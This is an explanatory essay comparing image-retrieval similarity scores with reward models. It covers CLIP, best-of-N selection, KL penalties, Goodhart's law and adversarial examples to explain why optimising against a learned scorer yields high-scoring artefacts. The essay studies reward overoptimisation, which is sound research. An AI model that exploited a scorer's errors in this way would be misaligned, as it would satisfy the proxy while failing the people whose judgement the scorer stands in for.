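# Why a score that ranks existing images well can fail when outputs are generated to maximise it

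## Image retrieval, reward models and the comparison between them

Image retrieval is the task of finding the pictures in a collection that fit a request. Many systems use a neural network to give each picture a learned similarity score for how well it matches the request, then show the highest-scoring pictures first. Developers also use learned scores to train AI models. They have no formula for whether an answer is helpful or a picture is attractive, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer, and then adjust the model that produces the outputs until they score well. Both kinds of score are used in place of a person's judgement of the candidates, so image search is a useful analogy for reward models.

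When someone searches a photo library for "a dog on a beach", the software scores every picture against those words and shows the best matches first. The pictures existed before the search, and the people who took them weren't trying to raise the score. An image generator, a model that produces pictures from text, can be trained to raise the same score for the same words. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure changes the generator a little to make pictures like the high scorers more likely. The score then affects what the pictures look like, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the highest-scoring ones still look like a dog, a beach or a photograph.

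A scorer is any learned function that assigns a number to a candidate. A candidate's true value is how good or relevant it is according to the human judgement that the scorer stands in for.

### How retrieval by similarity works

A text search over images begins with two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the two kinds of list have the same length, so that the software can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$ and $g(q)$ the embedding of query $q$, both scaled to length 1, then

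$$s(q,x) = \cos(g(q), f(x)) = g(q)\cdot f(x).$$

The system computes this number for each picture and sorts the pictures by it. A picture's embedding does not depend on the query, so a library can compute all the embeddings once and store them.

The best-known pair of such networks is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs, which gave about a billion possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raised the cosine similarity of the 32,768 real pairings and lowered it for all the others. CLIP was trained without an explicit definition of relevance, using only the words people had put beside pictures. Its training task was to distinguish the right caption from thousands of captions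 that belonged to other images.

Researchers knew long before CLIP that computed similarity could differ from human judgement. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a review from 2000, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues defined the semantic gap as a "lack of coincidence" between the information that one can extract from visual data and the meaning those data have "for a user in a given situation". They attributed most of the disappointment with early retrieval systems to builders' failure to recognise this gap. These systems compared colours, textures and outlines. *Approaches, Challenges and Future Direction of Image Retrieval* (Wang, Mohamad and Ismail, 2010) gives the example of a user who wanted a sunset when the software could look only for red and yellow.

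In *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval*, Pavlidis (2008) compared a brightened copy of a dog photograph with the original and with a different picture. On one set of image features, the copy was at distance 25 from the original and 0 from the different picture, which made the copy and the different picture indistinguishable on those features. On another set, the distances were 42 and 23, so the copy was again closer to the wrong image.

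The gap widens as the request becomes more general. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) notes that it almost vanishes when someone is looking for edited copies of one photo, because the system only needs a list of changes to ignore, such as cropping and brightness. A system with such a list would have passed Pavlidis's test. Barz and Denzler add that two users who submit the same example image may want different things, in which case no function of query and picture alone can be right for both.

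### Errors on ordinary collections

Learned embeddings narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the remaining errors appear on ordinary photographs, without any optimisation. In *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) use a search for four apples as an example of results that violate the user's intent. They also note that a model searching a huge database may return pictures that match the query exactly but look bad. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP retrieves images that don't reflect the "not" in a query.

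*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) took short, correct descriptions of images and added one plausible but false detail to each, such as zebras that are not in the picture. The false detail should lower the score. On images from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, CLIP scored the correct short description higher in only 34.0% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. When the added detail was a false relation between objects, the figure was 27.8%. The experiment ranks captions for an image, whereas a search engine ranks images for a query, but both use the same score. The result also hints at the problem with optimisation, because someone writing captions only to get a high CLIP score could often raise it by adding plausible false details.

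Part of the explanation is that people writing captions leave out what the picture already makes obvious. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web-scale training set, really describe a spatial relation and another 0.1% a negation, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". A model trained on such captions gets little practice in these skills, and Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and more data of the same kind did not make up for this. The training task may also be at fault. Kargi and colleagues blame the matching of whole captions to whole images, which gives a model little reason to learn any single detail. Their own version of CLIP, with extra training on the parts of captions, got 76.4% of the same comparisons right.

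Search companies cope with these problems by using more than one score. According to Zhang and colleagues, products such as Google and Bing run a semantic search first, then pass the results through several quality filters or re-rankers, which are models that reorder a short list. Systems that look for one particular building or object have long had a similar safeguard. They check whether the matching details of the top candidates also have a matching geometric layout, and discard the false matches. Users can then skip any wrong images that remain.

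### How developers train and use reward models

A reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. The reward model, a network that returns a single number $r$ for each output, then has to account for the annotators' choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers output $a$ to output $b$ at

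$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero. The comparisons constrain the score only for outputs similar to those the annotators saw. For other outputs, the network still returns a score, with no indication that it is extrapolating.

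Some reward models for images are built from CLIP, which is also used for image search. Of the reward models that *CARINOX* (2025) lists, HPS and PickScore are CLIP models with further training on human preferences, while ImageReward is a separate network trained on human evaluations.

Developers use a trained reward model in two ways, both of which involve a policy, the model that generates the candidates. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N candidates for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also calls this "reranking", a term search engineers use too. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by repeatedly sampling outputs, scoring them and adjusting the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook,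 presents collecting comparisons, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model and then training the policy as the canonical pipeline for learning from human feedback.

Either way the outputs move away from what the policy would have produced unaided, its reference distribution. KL divergence measures how far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

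where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ after optimisation and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ its probability before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a policy drops half of its former outputs (half by probability) and doubles the probability of each of the rest. It has then moved by $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Best-of-N moves the distribution by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake, and so developers usually add one. They maximise

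$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

in which the constant $\beta$ sets the price of each nat.

Overoptimisation means raising the score past the point where true value starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the onset in terms of a KL budget, a distance from the reference policy beyond which performance can plateau or degrade because the reward model is a proxy for the true reward.

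### Where the comparison holds and where it stops

Much of the analogy is sound. A similarity score and a reward model are both learned approximations of human judgement, with CLIP trained on captions and the reward model on comparisons. Developers check both by testing how well they rank items that were not in the training data, and both can do respectably. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP almost as one would test a reward model. For each of 150 queries, people compared two groups of retrieved images, with 30 annotations per comparison, and the researchers checked whether CLIP's average similarity was higher for the group that most annotators chose. With each comparison weighted by how lopsided the vote was, CLIP agreed with the majority 68.1% of the time on which group matched the query better, and 62.1% on which looked better. Human experts reached 87.8% and 85.0%, so CLIP is usable for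 this task but well below human performance.

The fixes for reward models also resemble those used in image retrieval. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) trains a system that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The reward is based partly on CLIP similarity, is zero for any image below a minimum similarity, and in one version is multiplied by a predicted aesthetic score. A search engine with a relevance cut-off and a quality filter does roughly the same.

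Image retrieval and optimisation against a reward model differ in where the candidates come from and whether the score influenced how they were made. A photo library is a fixed collection that existed before the scorer. A policy in training generates new candidates, and each update makes them depend more on the scorer, including its errors. Best-of-N sampling from a policy that has not been trained on the score is an intermediate case. Its candidates are new, but the score did not influence how they were generated, so the N samples resemble a small temporary library. A collection may not stay fixed, though. Once people upload images in order to rank well, a web index begins to resemble the output of a policy.

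In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied preference training to retrieval from a fixed collection. They treated the search engine as a policy whose possible outputs are the images in a database. For each of 80,000 synthetic queries, they retrieved 400 images from a pool of 75 million, used relevance and aesthetics models to rank 25 of them, and turned the rankings into preference pairs. They then trained the encoders on these pairs, using a loss derived from the same KL-penalised objective that developers use for language models. Training CLIP this way raised its agreement with the human majority from 68.1% to 73.1% on relevance and from 62.1% to 71.7% on aesthetics. The share of captions for which the right image came first barely changed on two standard retrieval tests, going from 37.8% to 38.1% on one and from 68.7% to 67.2% on the other.

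In this case, the gains from training against learned judges carried over to human judgement. This is limited evidence, because Zhang and colleagues kept the encoders close to their starting point with the KL term and a share of the original training loss, and did not set out to find where more pressure would begin to hurt. The set-up also limited the possible damage. Training could only reorder existing photographs, so the worst possible result was a badly chosen picture that someone had taken for reasons unrelated to the score.

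Without that cap, maximising the score can produce artefacts, which are items with a high score and a low true value, whatever their cause. There are three candidate explanations. The first is distribution shift, in which the scorer has to judge items unlike those it was trained and tested on, so its test accuracy no longer applies. The second is search aimed at the score. A procedure that keeps whatever scores highest will keep overrated candidates along with good ones, and more search gives it more chances to find them. The third is the loss of the natural-data prior, the distribution of things that people or the world produce. A photo library can contain only draws from that distribution, while a generator or a search over pixels can reach images that no camera would record and nobody would draw. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) make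 a related distinction when they say that interpreting embedding similarity as shared meaning is powerful on natural data but less clear away from it.

The causes can occur separately. A hospital that runs CLIP over its X-rays has a distribution shift without any search for the scorer's mistakes. A search through a billion holiday photographs selects heavily for a high score but leaves the natural-data prior in place. Training a generator tends to involve all three causes at once, so its failures can be striking but hard to attribute to any one of them. Evidence from larger collections bears mostly on selection, and evidence from planted images shows what happens when a few items fall outside the prior. Direct searches over pixels remove the prior almost entirely. Experiments that vary the KL distance, or compare best-of-N with a trained policy on the same reward model, come closest to separating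 the effect of the amount of optimisation from the effect of its kind.

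## What theory says about picking from a fixed collection

The simplest model of a photo library is $N$ independent draws from the natural-data prior $P$. Returning the top-scoring picture is then best-of-N sampling with $P$ in place of the starting policy, so theorems about best-of-N for language models also apply to libraries.

### What the size of the collection rules out

A search can return a picture only if the library contains it. Each draw has probability $P(x)$ of being picture $x$, so the chance that $x$ appears anywhere among the $N$ draws is at most $N$ times $P(x)$. The chance that the search returns $x$ cannot be higher than that. If $P_N$ is the distribution of the returned picture, then

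$$P_N(x) \le N\,P(x).$$

The bound holds for any rule that picks one item out of $N$, however bad the rule is, because the argument does not depend on any property of the scorer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution for the case in which no two outputs have the same score:

$$P_N(x) = F(x)^N - F^-(x)^N,$$

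where $F(x)$ is the probability that a fresh draw from $P$ scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by exactly $P(x)$. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the $N$th power widens the gap between them at most $N$-fold, which gives the same bound again.

If a picture outscores a fraction $u$ of everything $P$ produces, best-of-N multiplies its density by $Nu^{N-1}$. This factor reaches $N$ only at the very top of the ranking and is close to zero almost everywhere else. With 64 candidates, about 47% of the returned pictures come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that developers usually grade reward models by averages over the whole range of scores, most of which best-of-N never uses.

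The bound also applies to classes of pictures. If the artefacts for some query have total probability $e$ under $P$, the search returns one of them with probability at most $1-(1-e)^N$, which is at most $Ne$. Suppose that $e$ is one in a billion. With the same scorer throughout, a library of a million pictures has about a 0.1% chance of containing an artefact, a library of a billion has about a 63% chance, and a library of ten billion almost certainly contains one. An ordinary picture may still outscore the artefact, but artefacts score highly by definition, so it is prudent to assume that a library that contains one will return it. These figures are for a single query. A picture can be an artefact for one request and a good answer to another, so a library that serves many different requests has many chances to return an artefact.

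Pictures in a real library are not independent draws, since people upload several versions of the same photo and repost one another's pictures. The bound $Ne$ still holds, because the expected number of artefacts among $N$ draws is $Ne$ whether or not the draws are independent. It matters more that every picture comes from $P$. Once someone adds pictures made to score well, $e$ is no longer the probability that a picture in the library is an artefact.

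A similar argument limits the average size of the scorer's mistakes. Let the error be the difference between the score and the true value, measured on the same scale. The absolute error on the returned picture cannot exceed the sum of the absolute errors on all $N$ pictures, and the expected sum is $N$ times the average under $P$. So the expected absolute error on the returned picture is at most $N$ times its average under $P$. This limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as $N$ grows. With an average error of 0.01, it is 1 for a hundred pictures and 10,000 for a million. It is also very pessimistic for well-behaved errors. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of a billion is only about six standard deviations above the mean. The expected error can come close to the limit only if the scorer is nearly perfect on almost all pictures and very wrong on a few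 rare ones.

That kind of scorer is hard to detect by testing. Gui and colleagues consider two scorers for which score rank relates to true value in the same way except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores. They prove that when each scorer selects from $N$ items, the expected values of the two selections differ by at most $N\delta$ times the range of possible values. A defect in the top millionth of scores can therefore lower the expected value by at most 0.1% of the range in a search of a thousand pictures, but it can determine the result in a search of several million. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool that produced it.

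### The cost in KL divergence

The density factor also gives the KL divergence between the returned picture and an ordinary draw. It is the average of $\ln(Nu^{N-1})$ over returned pictures. For them the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/N$, and so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_N\,\|\,P) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to about 5.9 nats for a thousand pictures, 12.8 for a million and 19.7 for a billion. Each thousandfold increase in the library adds only about 6.9 nats.

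Papers on language models, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, often state this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the $N$ samples. Original photographs meet that condition, but a web index full of reposted copies may not. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of models, which can include image generators with continuous outputs. He also bounded the Rényi divergences, a family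 of measures that includes KL and gives more weight to the largest probability ratios as its parameter rises. As the parameter tends to infinity, his bound becomes $\ln N$, the logarithm of the $N$-fold density bound.

The density bound is the stronger of the two guarantees. KL divergence is an average, so it can be moderate even when a few outputs become vastly more likely than before. Selection from a billion pictures produces a KL divergence of 19.7 nats and makes no picture more than a billion times as likely. Another procedure could produce the same divergence with no limit on how much more likely a picture becomes.

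### Selecting on noise

Artefacts are an extreme case. A scorer is also slightly wrong about nearly every picture, and a search for the top score prefers pictures whose errors happen to be positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the result. Let the score be $S = V + Z$, where the true value $V$ and the error $Z$ are independent and both follow normal distributions. Then

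$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] - \mathbb{E}[V] = \bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The expected gain in value is a fixed share of the gain in score, and the rest is error. If value and error have equal variance, the share is half. In a library of a billion pictures, the top score would then be about 8.6 standard deviations of value above the average, and the picture with that score would be about 4.3 standard deviations better than average. A perfect scorer would find one about 6.1 better. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the value, the chosen picture would still be about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. The score would badly overstate the picture's quality in that case, but using it would still be much better than choosing at random.

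On these assumptions, the expected true value rises linearly with the score, so more search never lowers it, and a user who cares only about getting a good picture should search the largest library available. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true value fell at high scores, so at least one assumption failed in its experiments. The error may have had a different distribution, or it may have depended on the output. The paper's main hypothesis is that it depended on the output, because optimisation moves the answers away from those on which the reward model was trained.

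This formula is compatible with a result about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that, with normally distributed error, the correlation between score and value among only the top fraction of scorers tends to zero as that fraction shrinks, although extremely slowly. The pictures at the very top all have similar scores, so the small differences between them are mostly noise, but as a group they are still better than the pictures below them. The paper calls it weak Goodhart when further optimisation is merely useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm, and proves that the shape of the error's tail can determine which occurs.

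### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When a picture scores far above all the others, either it is unusually good and the scorer overrated it somewhat, or it is ordinary and the scorer overrated it by more. The tail of the error determines how much less likely the second explanation is. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times less likely than an error of 10, so a slightly better picture is by far the more plausible explanation. With a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same factor with each unit of error, the ratio is 2.7 however large the error. With a power law whose density falls as the fourth power of the error, the ratio is about 1.5 at an error of 10 and 1.04 at 100, so a very high score carries almost no information about quality.

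Gui and colleagues turn this into a theorem for values with an upper and a lower limit and errors independent of value. As the number of candidates grows, the expected value of the selected item approaches the highest possible value if the error is normal. With Laplace error, it rises to a plateau above the average. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average under $P$, so if some smaller number of candidates does better than a random choice, there is a best number, and adding candidates beyond it eventually loses the gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar split for values without an upper limit, using the average value of all items whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average returns to the population average. If the error has a light enough tail, the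 average grows without bound.

In the heavy-tailed case, the limit is the average, so the search ends up doing no better or worse than picking a photograph at random. Selection can still become counterproductive surprisingly early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between score and value. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no realistic image scorer would have a high enough correlation to safely select the top picture in a billion.

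Even when the theorem correctly predicts an eventual decline, the decline can come too late to matter for any library the scorer will search. Gui and colleagues simulated searches over up to 512 candidates, with errors drawn from Student's $t$ distributions, a heavy-tailed family that approaches the normal distribution as a parameter $\nu$ rises. For $\nu$ between 2.5 and 6, value fell within the 512 candidates at all six levels of correlation tested. For $\nu = 30$ it kept rising, although the theorem predicts the same eventual return to the average. The return scales as $N^{-1/\nu}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. With $\nu = 30$, this factor is still 0.81 at 512 candidates and would be about 0.5 at a billion.

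Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty in policy training. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that produces outputs scoring above some level $t$ with probability about $c/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by roughly $c$. If the scores are heavy-tailed, such outputs were not very rare under the original policy, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The true value need not improve. This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find one.

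The available measurements don't suggest that heavy-tailed errors are the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two language reward models, and used one of the models to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests and ambiguous in the third, which used random text. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains in score. Normal-looking scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and the sampling and search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. If the errors do have light tails, something else has to explain why other researchers saw true value fall, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value.

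### Errors that depend on the value

Dependence between the error and the true value can do more damage than heavy tails, even when the errors are normal. Gui and colleagues let the spread of the error vary with the true value. As the number of candidates grows, the selected item's true value then tends to whichever value has the widest error, because extreme scores come mostly from the group with the largest spread, even if that group is worse on average. If the scorer is most erratic on bad pictures, searching enough candidates selects a bad picture, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation of this case, four of six settings showed a clear decline within 512 candidates. The score's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders candidates overall, still reached 0.828 in one of the settings that failed, so an ordinary test of the scorer would not have revealed the problem.

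A scorer can fail even if it is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of value. The error has a variance of 4 for pictures within one standard deviation of the average value and is exactly zero for all others. Very high scores come almost entirely from these middling pictures, because an ordinary picture with a large positive error is much more common than an exceptional picture. Kwa and colleagues say that value approaches 0 as the score rises. Working it through gives a limit of 1, because the highest scores tend to come from the best of the middling pictures, but value still stops rising however high the score goes.

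El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of value, and only the thickness of its tail differs. If the tail is thickest for the worst items, the expected value of the selected items can fall without limit. But when errors depend on value, the thickness of the tail alone doesn't reliably predict the effect of selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors go with low values and the value cannot be below zero. More selection drives the value towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what we would expect if error and value were independent.

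These results describe what happens as $N$ grows without bound. A library of fixed size caps $N$, and a search can't return anything worse than the library's worst picture, so the harm can't be infinite.

### Competition between good and bad candidates

The most usable version of the theory divides candidates into good and bad and compares the highest score in each group. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked it out for questions with checkable answers, where good means correct. Suppose the scores of good candidates are normally distributed with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and those of bad candidates are normally distributed with mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The highest of $N$ normal draws lies near $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so as $N$ grows, the standard deviations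 come to matter more than the means. Good candidates can therefore score higher on average and still be unlikely to supply the top score at large $N$, if the scores of bad candidates vary more.

Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of candidates at which the best bad score catches up with the best good one:

$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_g-\mu_b)^2}{2(\sigma_b-\sigma_g)^2}\right).$$

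If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, the exponent is 8 and the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviations differed by 0.5, the crossover would come at about 7 candidates, and if they differed by 0.15, it would come at more than four billion. Anyone using the formula to set a safe library size would therefore need to know the spread of the scores very precisely.

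Yano and colleagues describe $N^*$ as a leading-order estimate. It marks where the two top scores are equal, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks, and it doesn't account for how common good candidates are. They also give a refined equation that uses the number of candidates in each group. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, this equation doubles the estimate to about 6,000. If only one candidate in ten is good and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the equation has no solution, because the best bad candidate scores higher than the best good one at every size. This matters for image search, where relevant pictures are usually a tiny minority. If a hundred pictures in a library of a million fit the request, with the same standard deviations, the means have to differ by about 3.5 before the best relevant picture can be expected to rank first.

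Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers per pair scored by six reward models. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers the wider spread, which is the condition for an eventual decline. Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 candidates. With one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. Within that average, accuracy on one group of problems fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. For many other problems, the crossover either lay beyond 8,192 candidates or did not exist.

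The normal curve is also a rough fit. On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward model's scores passed a statistical test for normality 41% of the time for correct answers, but only 8.6% of the time for incorrect ones. The formula depends on the upper tail of the incorrect answers' scores, so its predictions for real data are best read as orders of magnitude. The theory also assumes that every candidate is either right or wrong, whereas relevance in image search is a matter of degree. It is safer to apply the theory's qualitative conclusion to image search than its numbers. Search results can get worse as a library grows, even though the scorer prefers good pictures on average.

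A fixed collection limits the damage from a scorer's errors because its source restricts the kinds of images it contains and its size limits how rare under $P$ those images are likely to be. The errors themselves remain. If a network gives its highest scores to television static, that error is harmless when ranking holiday photographs only because the collection contains no static.

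## What theory says changes when the candidate itself is optimised

The bounds for fixed collections assume that every candidate is drawn from the natural-data prior $P$. That assumption fails once the score influences how the candidates are made. A search over pixels can produce television static even if no library contains it, and so can a generator whose training rewards static.

### Separating the three causes

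Let $v(x)$ be the true value of picture $x$, $s(x)$ its score on the same scale, and $e(x) = s(x) - v(x)$ the scorer's error. Suppose developers test the scorer on draws from $P$ and then use it on candidates from another distribution $Q$. The ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ measures how much more common each picture has become. As long as $Q$ produces nothing that $P$ never produces, the average error on the new candidates is

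$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] = \mathbb{E}_P[e] + \mathrm{Cov}_P(w, e).$$

A test measures only the first term. The covariance is positive when the pictures that have become more common tend to be overrated ones.

Distribution shift means only that $w$ differs from 1 somewhere. A shift does not by itself favour overrated pictures, so the covariance could have either sign.

Search makes $w$ depend on the score, so it favours positive errors, as selection from a library does. If error and value are independent under $P$ and $w$ rises with the score, the covariance cannot be negative.

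Loss of the prior removes the limit on $w$. In best-of-N, $w$ never exceeds $N$. Gradient ascent on a picture repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the score,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla s(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. $P$ does not appear in this rule, so a picture's rarity under natural data does nothing to hold the search back. If the search arrives at a picture with $P(x) = 0$, then $w$ is infinite and the covariance formula no longer applies. No test on draws from $P$, however large, would have included that picture.

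Test accuracy can be excellent despite this, because an average under $P$ weights each defect by its probability. A class of pictures that makes up one in a billion draws and is overrated by 6 points adds 0.000000006 to the average error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network misjudge them), concludes that a function can be right almost always on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search.

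The essay describes an experiment on artificial data that helps to separate the causes. A network had to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million fresh ones. Yet its decision boundary was wrong along most axes and cut through the spheres, so some points on them were misclassified. A search could find these errors without leaving the kind of data on which the network had been trained and tested.

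Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured what happens when a search leaves the data. They wrote a program that draws curves and trained a classifier on 66 million of its pictures to recognise which curves cross themselves. The classifier was right on 98.75% of new pictures. A gradient search that changed pixels by barely visible amounts reduced this to 12.86%. They then ran the same kind of search on the parameters of the curves, so that the program could have drawn every picture it tried, and recomputed the correct answer each time. Accuracy was still 94.8% at the most damaging of nine search sizes.

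Searching only among real curves therefore raised the error rate from about 1% to 5%, while searching without that restriction raised it to 87%. The search sizes in the two settings are not directly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The restricted search kept only part of the prior, because it could move to a strange curve as easily as to a common one. Kindermans and Staats also found that training the classifier on noisy pictures gave similar protection against pixel changes. This suggests that leaving the prior causes errors mainly through distribution shift, because the search reaches pictures the classifier has learned nothing about.

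### Why artefacts can be rare and still close by

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for CLIP, consists of 150,528 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ such pictures. If only one in $10^{100{,}000}$ of them were an artefact, there would still be more than $10^{262{,}000}$ artefacts. Almost all possible pictures look like static, and $P$ gives them practically no probability, so this many artefacts can exist without any appearing in a photo library.

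A search also has to be able to reach the images that the score gets wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that first described adversarial examples, suggested that they are extremely improbable and yet found near virtually every test image. It compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a real number chosen at random is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that the comparison doesn't explain how a trained network would come to have such pockets of error.

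Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a geometric account that needs no pockets. Take a photograph made of $n$ numbers and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The noisy copy is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away from the original, but along any one fixed direction it has typically moved only about $\sigma$. Now suppose that the scorer misjudges everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and that a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies (less than half) land there. The distance from the photograph to the boundary is then

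$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a small picture of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Making errors much rarer increases the distance to the nearest one surprisingly little. At an error rate of one in a billion the distance is 0.60, and at one in $10^{100}$ it is about 2.1, still less than half the distance to a typical noisy copy. Nobody would ever find an error that rare by adding random noise, but a short step in the right direction reaches it, and the gradient gives that direction.

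Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors of several image classifiers at roughly the distance given by the formula. They also used a theorem about the normal distribution that holds for a set of any shape. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies fall in the set, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of it. A flat boundary keeps the set as far away as possible, so any other shape can only bring the errors closer. The set need not consist of classification errors, so the theorem also applies to the set of all pictures that score above some level. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial examples that differ from the original in only a few coordinates, and treats them as a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of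 labelled regions.

For CLIP itself, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of pictures whose cosine similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. Natural pictures that fit a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" reach only about 0.3, and white noise gets about 0.25. To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the score reached 0.6. They measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

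$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 150,528 if they vary equally in every direction. For CLIP's high scorers it exceeded 135,000. For natural pictures of one kind of scene it was about 20. A caption of random letters gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the results for real captions.

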